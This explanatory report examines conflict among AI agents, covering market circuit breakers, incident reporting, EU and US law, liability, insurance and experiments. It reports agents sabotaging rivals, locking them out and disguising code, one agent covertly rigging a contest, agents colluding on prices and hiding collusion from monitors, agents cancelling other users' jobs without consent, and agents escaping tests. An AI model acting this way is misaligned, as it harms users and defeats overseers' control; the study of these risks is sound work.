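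Delays can help when many agents react to the same news. Suppose an insurer cuts its price slightly and 100,000 shopping agents switch to it within a minute. The insurer raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents all switch to the next company, which then raises its price too. A mandatory wait between choosing an insurer and switching would give companies time to adjust and people time to intervene.

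Operators can also limit what agents may do. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who mistakenly authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on computer equipment, then lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only when the negotiation began, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The marketplace could prevent this by making agents check their authority again just before they close a deal.

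These measures make agents less useful, since much of an agent's value comes from acting quickly without supervision. Operators therefore have a reason to keep the limits loose until something goes wrong.

### Automatic halts and the 2010 flash crash

A circuit breaker stops activity automatically when a measurement crosses a limit. A sudden crash in the US stock market on 6 May 2010 tested this mechanism and temporarily wiped about $1 trillion off share values.

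An investment fund was using a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 index of large American companies and were worth $4.1 billion. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program sold about 35,000 of them between 2:32 and 2:45 pm. By then, orders to buy a fund that tracks the same index had fallen to a quarter of their morning level. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover, although the fund's program kept selling until 2:51.

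The safeguard worked before anyone had established the cause. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published their findings on 30 September, almost five months later, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. This is good evidence that an operator can limit damage without understanding its cause.

But the pause covered only one product. Trading in many individual shares broke down at about the same time, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The US already had market-wide circuit breakers, but Benzinga's *SEC Report* notes that none was triggered, even though the Dow Jones fell by about 9%.

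In June 2010 the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual shares, starting with a pilot for companies in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, all US exchanges had to stop trading it for five minutes (CNN Money, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). In September the SEC extended the rule to companies in the Russell 1000 index and to some exchange-traded funds (Misunderstood Finance, *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010*, 2010).

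The halt had to apply on every exchange because a halt in one place can spread harm to others. During the crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares to give buyers time to arrive, but its competitors did not. Sellers in a hurry could go to exchanges with fewer buyers and push prices down further there. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that the regulators' early hypothesis was that this difference made the crash worse. Many traders also had their own automatic pauses, which protect the traders who use them but leave sellers with nobody to trade with if many buyers pause at once.

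It is also hard to decide how long a halt should last. The regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

Another difficulty is how much to tell participants. Exchanges cancelled only trades more than 60% away from a reference price, so the sale of a $40 share for $15 could be cancelled, but a sale for $17 could not. Misunderstood Finance reports that uncertainty about such decisions can make traders less willing to trade. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the exact triggers of some circuit breakers for AI agents so that the agents can't exploit them. But hidden triggers may create the same uncertainty and make honest participants withdraw early.

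A codebase could have a circuit breaker too. If two agents overwrite each other's changes to a file ten times in an hour, the platform could lock the file and alert both owners. This works because the platform can measure the damage as it builds up. A circuit breaker is much less useful against a single irreversible act, such as carrying out a threat.

### Arbitration and a route to a human

Stopping two agents does not settle their dispute. Reid and colleagues suggest that marketplace members agree in advance on who will arbitrate, what evidence counts and how long either side has to cancel a large deal. Each agent could also state its interpretation of the terms before a deal becomes final. If one agent uses "deadline" to mean the day of dispatch and the other uses it to mean the day of arrival, the marketplace can stop the deal before anything ships.

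Arbitration can also reduce the losses caused by the mismatched beliefs described at the start. Suppose a buyer and a seller could gain 100 between them, and an arbitrator will divide it if they fail to agree, for a fee of 10 each. If both expect the arbitrator to split it equally, each expects 40 after the fee, so both would do better to agree on an equal split themselves. If each wrongly expects the arbitrator to award it 70, each will insist on at least 60 and the talks will fail. They will then lose only 20 in fees, rather than the whole 100 they would lose without an arbitrator.

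Some disputes need a person because the agents have incompatible orders that only their owners can change. In Anthropic's experiment with rival coding agents, some agents agreed on a truce and asked for a human to intervene. A platform can make this easier by requiring every deployer to name someone who will answer such requests. People are slow, and reviewers would start to approve requests without reading them if they got too many, so platforms would have to reserve this route for large or irreversible decisions.

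### Reporting incidents and the 2026 memo

Incident reports can reveal problems that no single company would notice. For example, a malicious instruction hidden on a website might cause one strange request at each of fifty companies. None of them would think much of it, but anyone who read all fifty reports would see the pattern.

Public incident databases mostly contain harms that were already public. Reid and colleagues argue that companies do not disclose many failures they find internally, partly to protect their reputations. A marketplace could make reporting a condition of entry. It would also need to collect data on costly failed negotiations, because a developer that does not expect conflict may see a failed deal as normal business and not report it.

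Reporting is one of five areas for action in a 2026 memo by the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The memo draws on a workshop in Paris with 40 experts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* summarises the areas:

| Area | Proposed action |
|---|---|
| Identify | Develop standard agent IDs and model registries |
| Evaluate | Test how agents interact, including whether they clash, collude or manipulate each other |
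| Monitor | Watch for problems continuously and contain them automatically, at the speed of AI systems |
| Report | Identify and report incidents before they become wider failures |
| Incentivise | Use liability, insurance and procurement standards to reward responsible behaviour |

The areas depend on each other. Without IDs, monitoring can reveal that agents are flooding a network but not who should stop them, and companies with no incentive to report will leave out their most embarrassing failures. It is less clear which actors are best placed to carry out each action, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* announced a follow-up seminar on that question.

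### How control slips away from the deployer

The answer depends on where the agents meet. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers, according to the rules that all the agents have in common:

| Tier | Example | Who can act | What the deployer can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One governing organisation | A company's own agents process insurance claims | The deployer | In principle, it can inspect, change or stop every agent |
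| Agreed common rules | Several companies' agents trade in a marketplace | Each deployer for its own agents, and the marketplace for what passes between them | Inspect the other agents, or reverse a completed deal alone |
| Open environment | An agent deals with strangers across the internet | Each deployer for its own agents, and voluntary groups for their members | Assume that other agents have a known owner or follow any rules |

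A deployer can move to a different tier without noticing. For example, a company might build a customer service agent for people, and customers might then start sending their own agents to it. Without any change by the company, its agent would be negotiating with systems that nobody tested it against. An agent can also leave a well-run marketplace if another agent persuades it to continue the conversation elsewhere.

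In an open environment, Reid and colleagues see two ways for a deployer to protect itself. It can restrict its agent so tightly that even a hostile counterpart could do little damage, though this makes the agent less useful. Or it can join voluntary ID and reputation systems and have its agent deal only with other agents that use them.

### What made teams of agents safer

Even a company that controls every agent may struggle to make them safe as a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

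It could not do both. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and discharging everyone else would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, about 35 points with two other models, and only 1 and 5 points with two less capable ones. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

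In the sepsis task, much of the problem was that each agent kept to its own part of the work. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. The link was weaker in the news task.

Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. In the sepsis task, telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety did not eliminate the gap either. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. Having only a safety lead was the next most reliable, and the written requirements alone helped only modestly.

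The teams were all made up of Claude models with a shared goal, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents with different goals. It does suggest that a shared environment needs someone who is responsible for the overall result and has the power to correct it. In a marketplace, one competitor's agent could hardly fill this role, so the operator or a regulator would have to.

### Rules that help agents agree may help them collude

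A cartel has to agree on a price, notice when a member undercuts it, and respond. Shared vocabulary, public offers, reputations and binding promises help agents avoid conflict, but they also make each of these steps easier. An operator that adds them to its marketplace to reduce conflict may therefore also help agents collude to raise prices for customers.

Suppose two agents sell the same product to 100 customers a day. Each unit costs the agents $10, and customers will pay up to $20. If both agents charge $20, each sells 50 units and makes $500 a day. An agent that cuts its price to $19 sells all 100 and makes $900 a day, until its rival matches the price and both make $450. If the rival takes a day to respond, the price cut gains $400 on the first day and loses $50 on each later day, so it is worthwhile if the agent cares mostly about the next week. If a public price list lets the rival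 respond immediately, the price cut gains nothing and both agents do better by staying at $20.

Anthropic tested how easily agents collude by putting between three and eight of them in a pricing game where all had the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

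Strong competition between sellers of the same product should also produce identical prices, close to the wholesale cost, so identical prices don't prove collusion. Anthropic calls the behaviour collusion but does not report how high the matched prices were. It also warns that agents running on the same model tend to act alike. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of their code. Agents from different developers might find it harder to match each other without talking.

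Still, the experiment suggests that banning private messages is not enough. Reid and colleagues distinguish open collusion from tacit collusion, in which agents learn from each other's prices, and from collusion through signals hidden in wording, timing or bids. Monitors can read messages and the agents' written reasoning, but training agents not to trigger these monitors may teach them to hide their collusion instead of stopping it. Operators can also look for suspicious patterns across the whole market. But prices that rise together may only reflect higher costs, so a regulator would need to know the sellers' costs too.

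Deployers profit from collusion and so have little reason to look for it. Reid and colleagues therefore argue that the marketplace must make monitoring compulsory. But a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may also profit from high prices, which is a reason to give a competition authority access to its data.

As with agreements between developers, an operator can support agents' agreements that only prevent conflict, such as which coding agent edits a file first, and leave prices to competition. But it can't easily hide prices from sellers' agents, because customers need to see them and the agents can look at the same page.

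### Surveillance and networks without an owner

The records that let an operator detect conflict also reveal a lot about people. An agent that shops, books appointments and negotiates bills leaves a detailed record of its owner's life, and an ID ties that record to a name. An agent's reputation score could become a score for its owner. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) lists implicit social scoring among the risks that could emerge from AI agents in social welfare.

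Better design can reduce how much information operators need. An agent could use cryptography to prove that its owner has enough money without revealing the balance, as Reid and colleagues suggest. The issuer of an ID could also keep the owner's name secret unless an arbitrator or court asks for it. These measures protect privacy in individual deals, but an operator looking for collusion still needs data on many deals. An operator that also runs its own agents could use that data to learn its competitors' limits.

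On the open internet, there may be no operator to set rules. Reid and colleagues find that the technical standards for decentralised IDs are mature, but that no widely trusted body issues these IDs to agents. As a model, they point to Let's Encrypt, a free service that made secure website certificates almost universal. Even if such a body existed, it could not force people who run agents on their own computers to register. No single operator could halt a failure that spreads through several networks, and one that tried might have to pay for the interruption.

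In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect a large economy of AI agents to emerge without a plan and with close links to the human economy. A crash among agents could then quickly affect people's savings and jobs. They therefore treat the strength of these links as a design choice. For instance, agents might trade in credits that convert into money only after a delay. The delay would contain some failures, but only in markets where someone has the authority to impose it.

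Governments could still act through companies that many agents depend on, such as payment networks and cloud providers. A payment network can refuse transactions from agents without an ID, wherever the agents run. This would not affect agents that clash without spending money, and it would give a few companies great power over who may use an agent.

### What operators and others must know

Developers need to know the least. They must give their agents working IDs and make them obey the rules of each environment, but they don't need to understand why agents clash. Deployers must know whether their agents deal with outsiders, which permissions they have given the agents, and who will respond when an agent asks for help.

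Operators need to recognise the symptoms of conflict, though not always its causes. The exchange in Chicago could stop a dangerous fall in prices before anyone had explained it, because someone had decided in advance what to measure and when to stop trading. An operator that has never considered bargaining failure may measure only traffic and fraud, and not notice that thousands of deals failed when they should have succeeded. Operators also need to know how a halt would affect other markets.

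Regulators must know enough about costs and prices to tell peaceful competition from collusion, and enough about operators to notice when the operators' interests differ from the public's. On networks without an operator, someone must first take responsibility for collecting this information.

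## Legal duties, liability and insurance

Even on networks where no operator sets the rules, laws can require developers to look for conflicts before they release a system, or hold them liable for the damage afterwards. A required search may uncover dangers the developer did not expect. Liability gives developers a reason to search even if nobody tells them what to look for.

### Conflict in the European Code of Practice

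The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from these models' unusual capabilities. One way to comply is to follow the voluntary Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's part on systemic risks. Appendix 1.3.2 lists model tendencies that might cause such risks, including collusion and "mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models/systems", and Appendix 1.3.3 adds interactions with other AI as another possible source.

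A signatory's duties on conflict depend on whether it decides that conflict creates a systemic risk. The signatory first lists possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then uses the appendices to consider where each might come from. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, would significantly affect the European market and could spread widely through products built on the model.

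If a risk from conflict meets these criteria, the developer must write scenarios, test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. It may release the model only if the risk stays within that limit, with a margin for error, and it must keep monitoring the model afterwards. If the risk does not meet the criteria, the developer does not have to take these steps.

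Every signatory must, however, analyse the four risks in Appendix 1.4: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, loss of human control, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Conflict among AI systems is not on the list. If two developers' purchasing agents failed to agree so often that hospitals ran short of supplies, either developer could decide that haggling needs no advanced capability and end its analysis there. If the agents hacked each other instead, the dispute might fall under cyberattacks.

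The Code does offer a way to reach developers who don't see the problem. Signatories must consider relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The AI Office could therefore warn every signatory about bargaining failure, and each would have to consider the warning when listing its risks. Signatories must also gather evidence from beyond their own models, for example by reviewing research or interviewing experts.

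### Who has signed, and what enforcement has brought

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that mentions conflict. Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code would restrict innovation, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not named as signatories either. The AI Act still applies to companies that offer models in Europe without signing, but they can comply in another way, which need not involve the Code's list.

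The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models.

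In the first serious cases, agents escaped from tests. One is the Hugging Face incident mentioned earlier, and in the other an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both developers voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

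In these cases, agents attacked outsiders rather than failing to agree with another developer's agents. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers doubt that it covers models still in testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats their coverage as an open question. The outcome of these cases still matters for conflicts between AI systems, because if the exemption applies, it could also cover a clash between two developers' unreleased systems.

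The AI Office has few people to check what developers tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office pays senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000, while METR offers $200,000 to $340,000 (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). An open letter that Uuk summarises warns that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. A developer that has overlooked the risk of conflict among AI systems can honestly declare that it found no such risk.

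### Harm that arises between companies

The AI Act assigns duties by role. One company may develop a model, another may build an agent from it, and a third may deploy the agent. When a hospital's buying agent negotiates with a supplier's selling agent, six companies may be involved. Each can fulfil its own duties without anyone having to examine how the two agents behave together.

Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which no participant has a complete view of the risk or full responsibility for it. Interactions between agents make the problem worse, because preventing harm requires information about the whole network, which no single company can collect. They suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already report under the Act. They also point out that companies that make the tools agents use often have no direct duties.

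The Act's one rule about interaction requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. But an agent that rejects an offer because it follows a different rule of fairness has not made an error in the usual sense. Many shopping and coding agents are also unlikely to count as high-risk, since that category covers uses such as recruitment and credit decisions. The obligations for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

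In *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), Nannini, Smith and colleagues note that the EU AI Act does not define "agent", and that the AI Office had published no specific guidance on agents by early 2026. They advise companies that build agents to list every action an agent takes, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Such a list would alert a company that had not realised its agent would interact with others, but it would not show whether those agents would conflict. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the Act's division between provider and deployer no longer works when an agent combines several components.

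American state laws leave a similar gap. California and New York have placed duties on large developers instead of on particular types of system. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires these developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, through help with weapons, loss of control, or serious crime committed without human oversight. Extortion is one of the listed crimes, so the definition might cover an AI system that carried out a ruinous threat, but not two systems that merely failed to agree. In the UK, the closest parallel is the law on self-driving cars, which mainly concerns who pays after an accident.

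### When ignorance is a defence

The AI Act gives victims no right to sue, so they have to rely on other laws. One option is a negligence claim, in which the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care to prevent a foreseeable harm.

In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that reasonable care means taking a precaution if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose two developers' systems have a 5% chance of a conflict that causes a loss of 1,000, and either developer could prevent it with a fix costing 20. The expected loss is 50, so a developer that knew this and did nothing would be negligent by Hand's standard.

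A developer that did not know of a danger might escape liability. Courts ask what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, so ignorance is a poor defence if competitors knew of the danger. But if the whole industry overlooked it, a victim will struggle to prove that anyone should have foreseen it. This becomes easier to prove as researchers publish warnings, and victims can now also cite the Code's mention of conflict.

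Negligence law can also discourage developers from looking for problems, because a developer that investigates a danger and decides not to fix it creates evidence against itself. A duty to investigate, like the one in the Code, requires developers to look anyway.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers must pay for damage caused by a defective product, even if they were careful. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that connect to it. Nannini and colleagues add that a breach of the AI Act's accuracy rules would be strong evidence of a defect.

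In most EU countries, a manufacturer can avoid liability for a defect if it proves that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed it. The test considers knowledge available to anyone, so ignoring published research does not protect a developer.

The directive would nevertheless not cover many conflicts. It lets individuals claim compensation for injury, damage to private property and lost private data, but not for purely financial losses, which are the main result of failed deals and market crashes. Nannini and colleagues apply it to a financial agent whose bad advice loses a client money, but that loss seems to fall outside the directive. A victim must also show that a product was defective. If two agents clash because each applies a different but reasonable rule of fairness, perhaps neither agent is defective.

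### Whether the prospect of paying changes anything

Strict liability changes a developer's conduct only if the developer expects a loss. In the example above, two developers who split the bill equally would each expect to pay 25, so each would do better to buy the fix for 20. Small changes to the example remove this incentive:

| Situation | Cost a developer expects without the fix | Is the fix worth 20 to it? |
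|---|---|---|
| Two developers know the risk and split the loss | 25 | Yes |
| One of the two believes the risk is only 0.5% | 2.5 | No |
| Five developers split the loss | 10 | No |
| Two developers split the loss, but each would be bankrupt after paying 300 | 15 | No |
| A developer sees no risk, but its insurer charges 25 unless it buys the fix | 25 | Yes |

With two developers, each will find the fix worth its price only if it believes the risk is above 4%. Even if both know the true risk, each would prefer the other to pay for the fix, so both may wait.

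Developers could learn from their losses, but they would learn slowly if losses were rare. If the 5% risk of a clash applies each year, there is a 60% chance that ten years will pass without one. Strict liability is therefore better at correcting frequent, small conflicts than at preventing a rare disaster.

### Dividing the bill

Real losses may be much harder to divide. Reid and colleagues warn that some harms come from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive contributor for a victim to pursue. Suppose 100 agents sell the same asset and its price collapses, although 60 sales would have been enough to cause the collapse. Under the usual legal test, a defendant caused a harm only if it would not have happened without the defendant's action. The price would have collapsed even if any one agent had not sold, so by this test none of them caused it. Agent IDs can show which agents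 sold, but they do not solve this problem.

One solution is to let the victim claim the whole loss from any company that shares responsibility, and leave that company to recover money from the others. This protects victims, but a rich developer may end up paying for others that have gone bankrupt.

Another option is to divide the loss by market share. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed this for a drug that had harmed the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. Many companies had sold the drug, and the daughters often could not tell whose product their mothers had taken. Victims of AI agents could likewise claim compensation without reconstructing thousands of interactions.

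But this method gives developers little reason to improve. If the expected loss is 50 and a developer with a tenth of the market removes a tenth of the danger, the expected loss falls by 5 but the developer saves only 0.5, so it would not pay even 1 for the fix.

A court could also examine the role of the operator whose platform the agents used to interact. *Operational Agency* (2026) considers agents that pick up harmful strategies from thousands of others, so that nobody can trace the harm to one person's choices. It argues that a court could still judge the operator's choice to let the agents interact without moderation, in the same way as a developer's decision to leave out content filters. This would give victims an identifiable defendant, except on networks without an operator.

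The UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 separates compensation from blame. If an insured self-driving car causes an accident, even partly, its insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. If two self-driving cars collided because each predicted that the other would give way, an injured passenger would not have to prove which company's software was at fault. The insurers would settle that between themselves, and after enough accidents they might notice which systems conflict.

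### What insurers could know, and what they cover

An insurer that understands a danger can use its premiums to encourage developers to reduce it. In the last row of the table, the developer has no theory of conflict and does not believe in the risk, but it buys the fix because its premium falls by more than the fix costs. One well-informed insurer could influence hundreds of developers this way.

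For insurance to reduce risk, developers must be required to buy it, because those who see no danger will not buy it voluntarily. Insurers must also charge less to developers who reduce their risk. If they charge everyone the same, insurance may increase the risk, because even a developer that knows the danger no longer has to pay for the harm.

Insurers offer little of this kind of cover in 2026. Nannini and colleagues cite an analysis that found traditional insurers are withdrawing through broad AI exclusions, while specialist insurers cover only narrow risks that are easier to assess. This leaves systemic, catastrophic and novel risks uninsured, probably including severe conflict between different developers' systems.

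Insurers have too little data to price the risk of conflicts among AI systems. If 100 similar agents run for a year without a loss, an insurer can be 95% confident only that each agent's annual risk of a loss is below about 3%. For a possible loss of 1,000, the fair premium could be anything from 0 to 30. A new version of the model may make this evidence out of date, and companies rarely share what they learn from incidents.

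Losses that happen together are also hard to insure. If 1,000 customers each have an independent 1% chance of making a claim in a year, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. But if all the customers use the same model and any failure would affect them all at once, the insurer may have no claims for decades and then receive 1,000 in a day.

Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, each nuclear reactor operator buys private insurance, and all operators contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, so an accident at one plant can cost every operator money. A similar fund for AI developers would give each a reason to care about clashes between other developers' systems. However, the fund would need a limit, and someone else would have to bear any loss above it.

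Lawsuits are a poor substitute for this kind of pricing. They can last for years, while developers replace their models within months. Many also end in confidential settlements, so other developers learn nothing from them. And no payment could make up for a conflict that destroyed a large part of the economy.

### Terms set by large customers

Large customers can act faster than courts by setting procurement standards like those recommended in the Cooperative AI Foundation's memo. For example, a national health service could buy agents only from developers that test them against other developers' systems, carry insurance for conflicts between agents, and report costly failed negotiations. If the contract is worth 200 in profit, a developer will pay 20 for a fix even if it doesn't believe the danger is real.

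The health service could set the same terms for its suppliers' agents. It would then influence both sides of a negotiation, which a deployer normally can't do. The terms would also affect developers that have not signed the Code, as long as they want the business.

Small customers have much less bargaining power and usually accept the developer's terms. Gardhouse and colleagues note that software companies have sometimes made users responsible for managing risks that the users may have no practical way to control. The AI Act allows the AI Office to write voluntary model terms for contracts between builders of high-risk systems and their suppliers. Similar terms for buyers of agents would give small customers wording to copy, though a developer could still reject it.

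### Whose knowledge the law relies on

A developer does not need to know much about conflicts between AI systems if an insurer or customer gives it a reason to buy the right fix. The insurer then has to know which systems conflict, how much damage they could do and which fixes work, which requires incident reports and test results from many developers. A customer can rely on a standard contract, but whoever writes the contract must know what to ask for.

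Legal duties to look for risks depend more on regulators. The AI Office would have to understand bargaining failure well enough to warn signatories about it, or to propose adding conflict to the risks every signatory must analyse. It would also need staff who can tell a thorough assessment from one that missed the problem.

When a conflict between AI systems causes a loss, judges need experts who can explain how two reasonable systems caused it together, and deployers need records of what their agents did. Deployers should also check in advance whether their insurance excludes AI agents, since they may have to bear the loss while developers dispute who caused it.

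## Experiments on whether AI systems clash when they meet

Insurers, regulators and developers need evidence that well-built systems clash before they spend money on preventing clashes. Optimists expect competent systems to settle their disputes, so they would treat a clash as a sign of poor ability or poor alignment, which developers already work on. Torges expects clashes even between systems that work well alone. Experiments can help decide between these views by comparing how agents perform alone and together, and by checking whether the difference shrinks as agents become more capable.

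### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic published the closest laboratory case in August 2026, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. It started three copies of the same Claude model and told each to rewrite one piece of server software in a different programming language. No agent knew at first that the others existed, so each had an order an owner might give without foreseeing a clash. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model and watched the agents for four hours.

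The agents fought as much because of mistaken beliefs as because of incompatible orders. With every model, agents whose work kept disappearing quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, rather than that a colleague had different orders. They began to sabotage each other while protecting their own work. Some locked rivals out of the system, set up programs that kept shutting down the rivals' work, or disguised their own code as another agent's. Each countermeasure gave the other agents more reason to believe they had an enemy.

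Some runs ended with one agent winning by force, some with all but one giving up, and some with a truce, while others never settled. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or remained unsettled, while 98% of runs with the more capable Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Agents that made peace typically realised that the others had conflicting orders rather than bad intentions. Many removed their sabotage, left written apologies and asked for a human to intervene.

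In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language made the software run best. The agent working in Rust, a fast language, privately looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions. The agents escaped the regress that Torges describes, but two of the users lost out through a procedure they had never approved. If such users complained, developers might train their next agents to be more stubborn.

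The truces are good evidence for the optimists. However, agents running on the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace. They could restore access afterwards, but if the first move had been irreversible, the truce would have come too late.

Anthropic concludes that neither greater intelligence nor the alignment of individual agents is enough to produce coordination. The 98% figure fits this conclusion poorly, but another of Anthropic's tests supports it better. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and each agent also knew something the others did not. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models only 17% to 36%. This shows that agents that do well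 alone can do badly in a group, although these agents shared a goal, so their failures were miscoordination rather than conflict.

The main weakness of the coding experiment is that the agents in each run were copies of one model. Copies may resolve conflicts more easily because they reason alike, but they can also all make the same mistake at once. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Anthropic's agents could talk to each other but all chose the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their total reward. It is therefore unclear whether agents from different developers would have clashed more or less.

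### One agent for each user, or one for everyone

Most agents will meet over something more ordinary, such as a shared calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) introduces 77 scenarios in which several users want more from a shared resource than it can provide. It compares one agent serving everyone with a team that has a separate agent for each user. The experiments used five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, though not every model in every setting, and usually ran each scenario 20 times.

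The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could communicate:

| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | A lead agent that puts the most valuable work first |
| Programmers share a queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
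| Urgent patients need appointments at a full clinic | 84% success | 71% success | Stricter instructions on booking |
| A group shares a food order or a booking | Met a user's special request about twice as often as the team | About half as often | Blocking payment until the agent has read its messages |

Many of the failures were mundane. In the computing setting, some agents never did anything, especially in larger teams. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, other agents nearly always sent the special request to the paying agent, but that agent had seen it before paying in only 47% to 67% of cases. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient on a later day rather than move a routine appointment.

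Other behaviour was closer to conflict. The OpenAI and Alibaba models cancelled or cut back other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually completed more valuable work overall, though that would not help a user whose job was cancelled. Whichever model the team used, an agent made a change that contradicted another user's special request in at least 65% of the group orders.

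These results only partly fit the definition of conflict, because a low total does not prove that every user lost. In the computing setting, the score also reflects only one standard of fairness, the largest total value, so a team that divided the budget evenly could score badly even if every user was content. But leaving much of the budget unused because agents never act cannot be justified under any standard of fairness.

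The remedies could be very effective, but they did not carry over from one setting to another. A lead agent with the right instructions raised the computing teams' scores above the single agent's in groups of four and eight, but not in the largest groups. When a lead controlled payment for the group orders, 47% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, hardly more than the 46% that succeeded when run again without changes. When payment was blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded. At the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

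A platform could block payment in this way even if no developer had foreseen the problem. But its operator would first have to discover that agents were paying before they read their messages. An operator who saw only that groups were failing might appoint a lead, which would have achieved almost nothing here.

Paliskara and colleagues plan to release 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench. It could raise awareness in the way Torges suggests, by showing developers how much users lose when their agents work separately. Cost may limit its use, since running every scenario once with an Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The published results compare models one at a time, so they do not show whether teams of models from different developers do worse.

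### Agents with different standards of fairness

In the 2021 experiments described earlier, Stastny and colleagues found that small programs with different standards of fairness cooperated badly. In one game, programs designed to punish cheating sometimes treated a different standard of fairness as cheating and punished it. The Claude agents similarly mistook conflicting orders for hostility.

Stastny and colleagues also tried a remedy. They built agents that accept several standards of fairness and switch when they recognise that the other side is following a different one. They scored each pair on a scale where 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the standards:

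| First player's standard | Second player's standard | Score |
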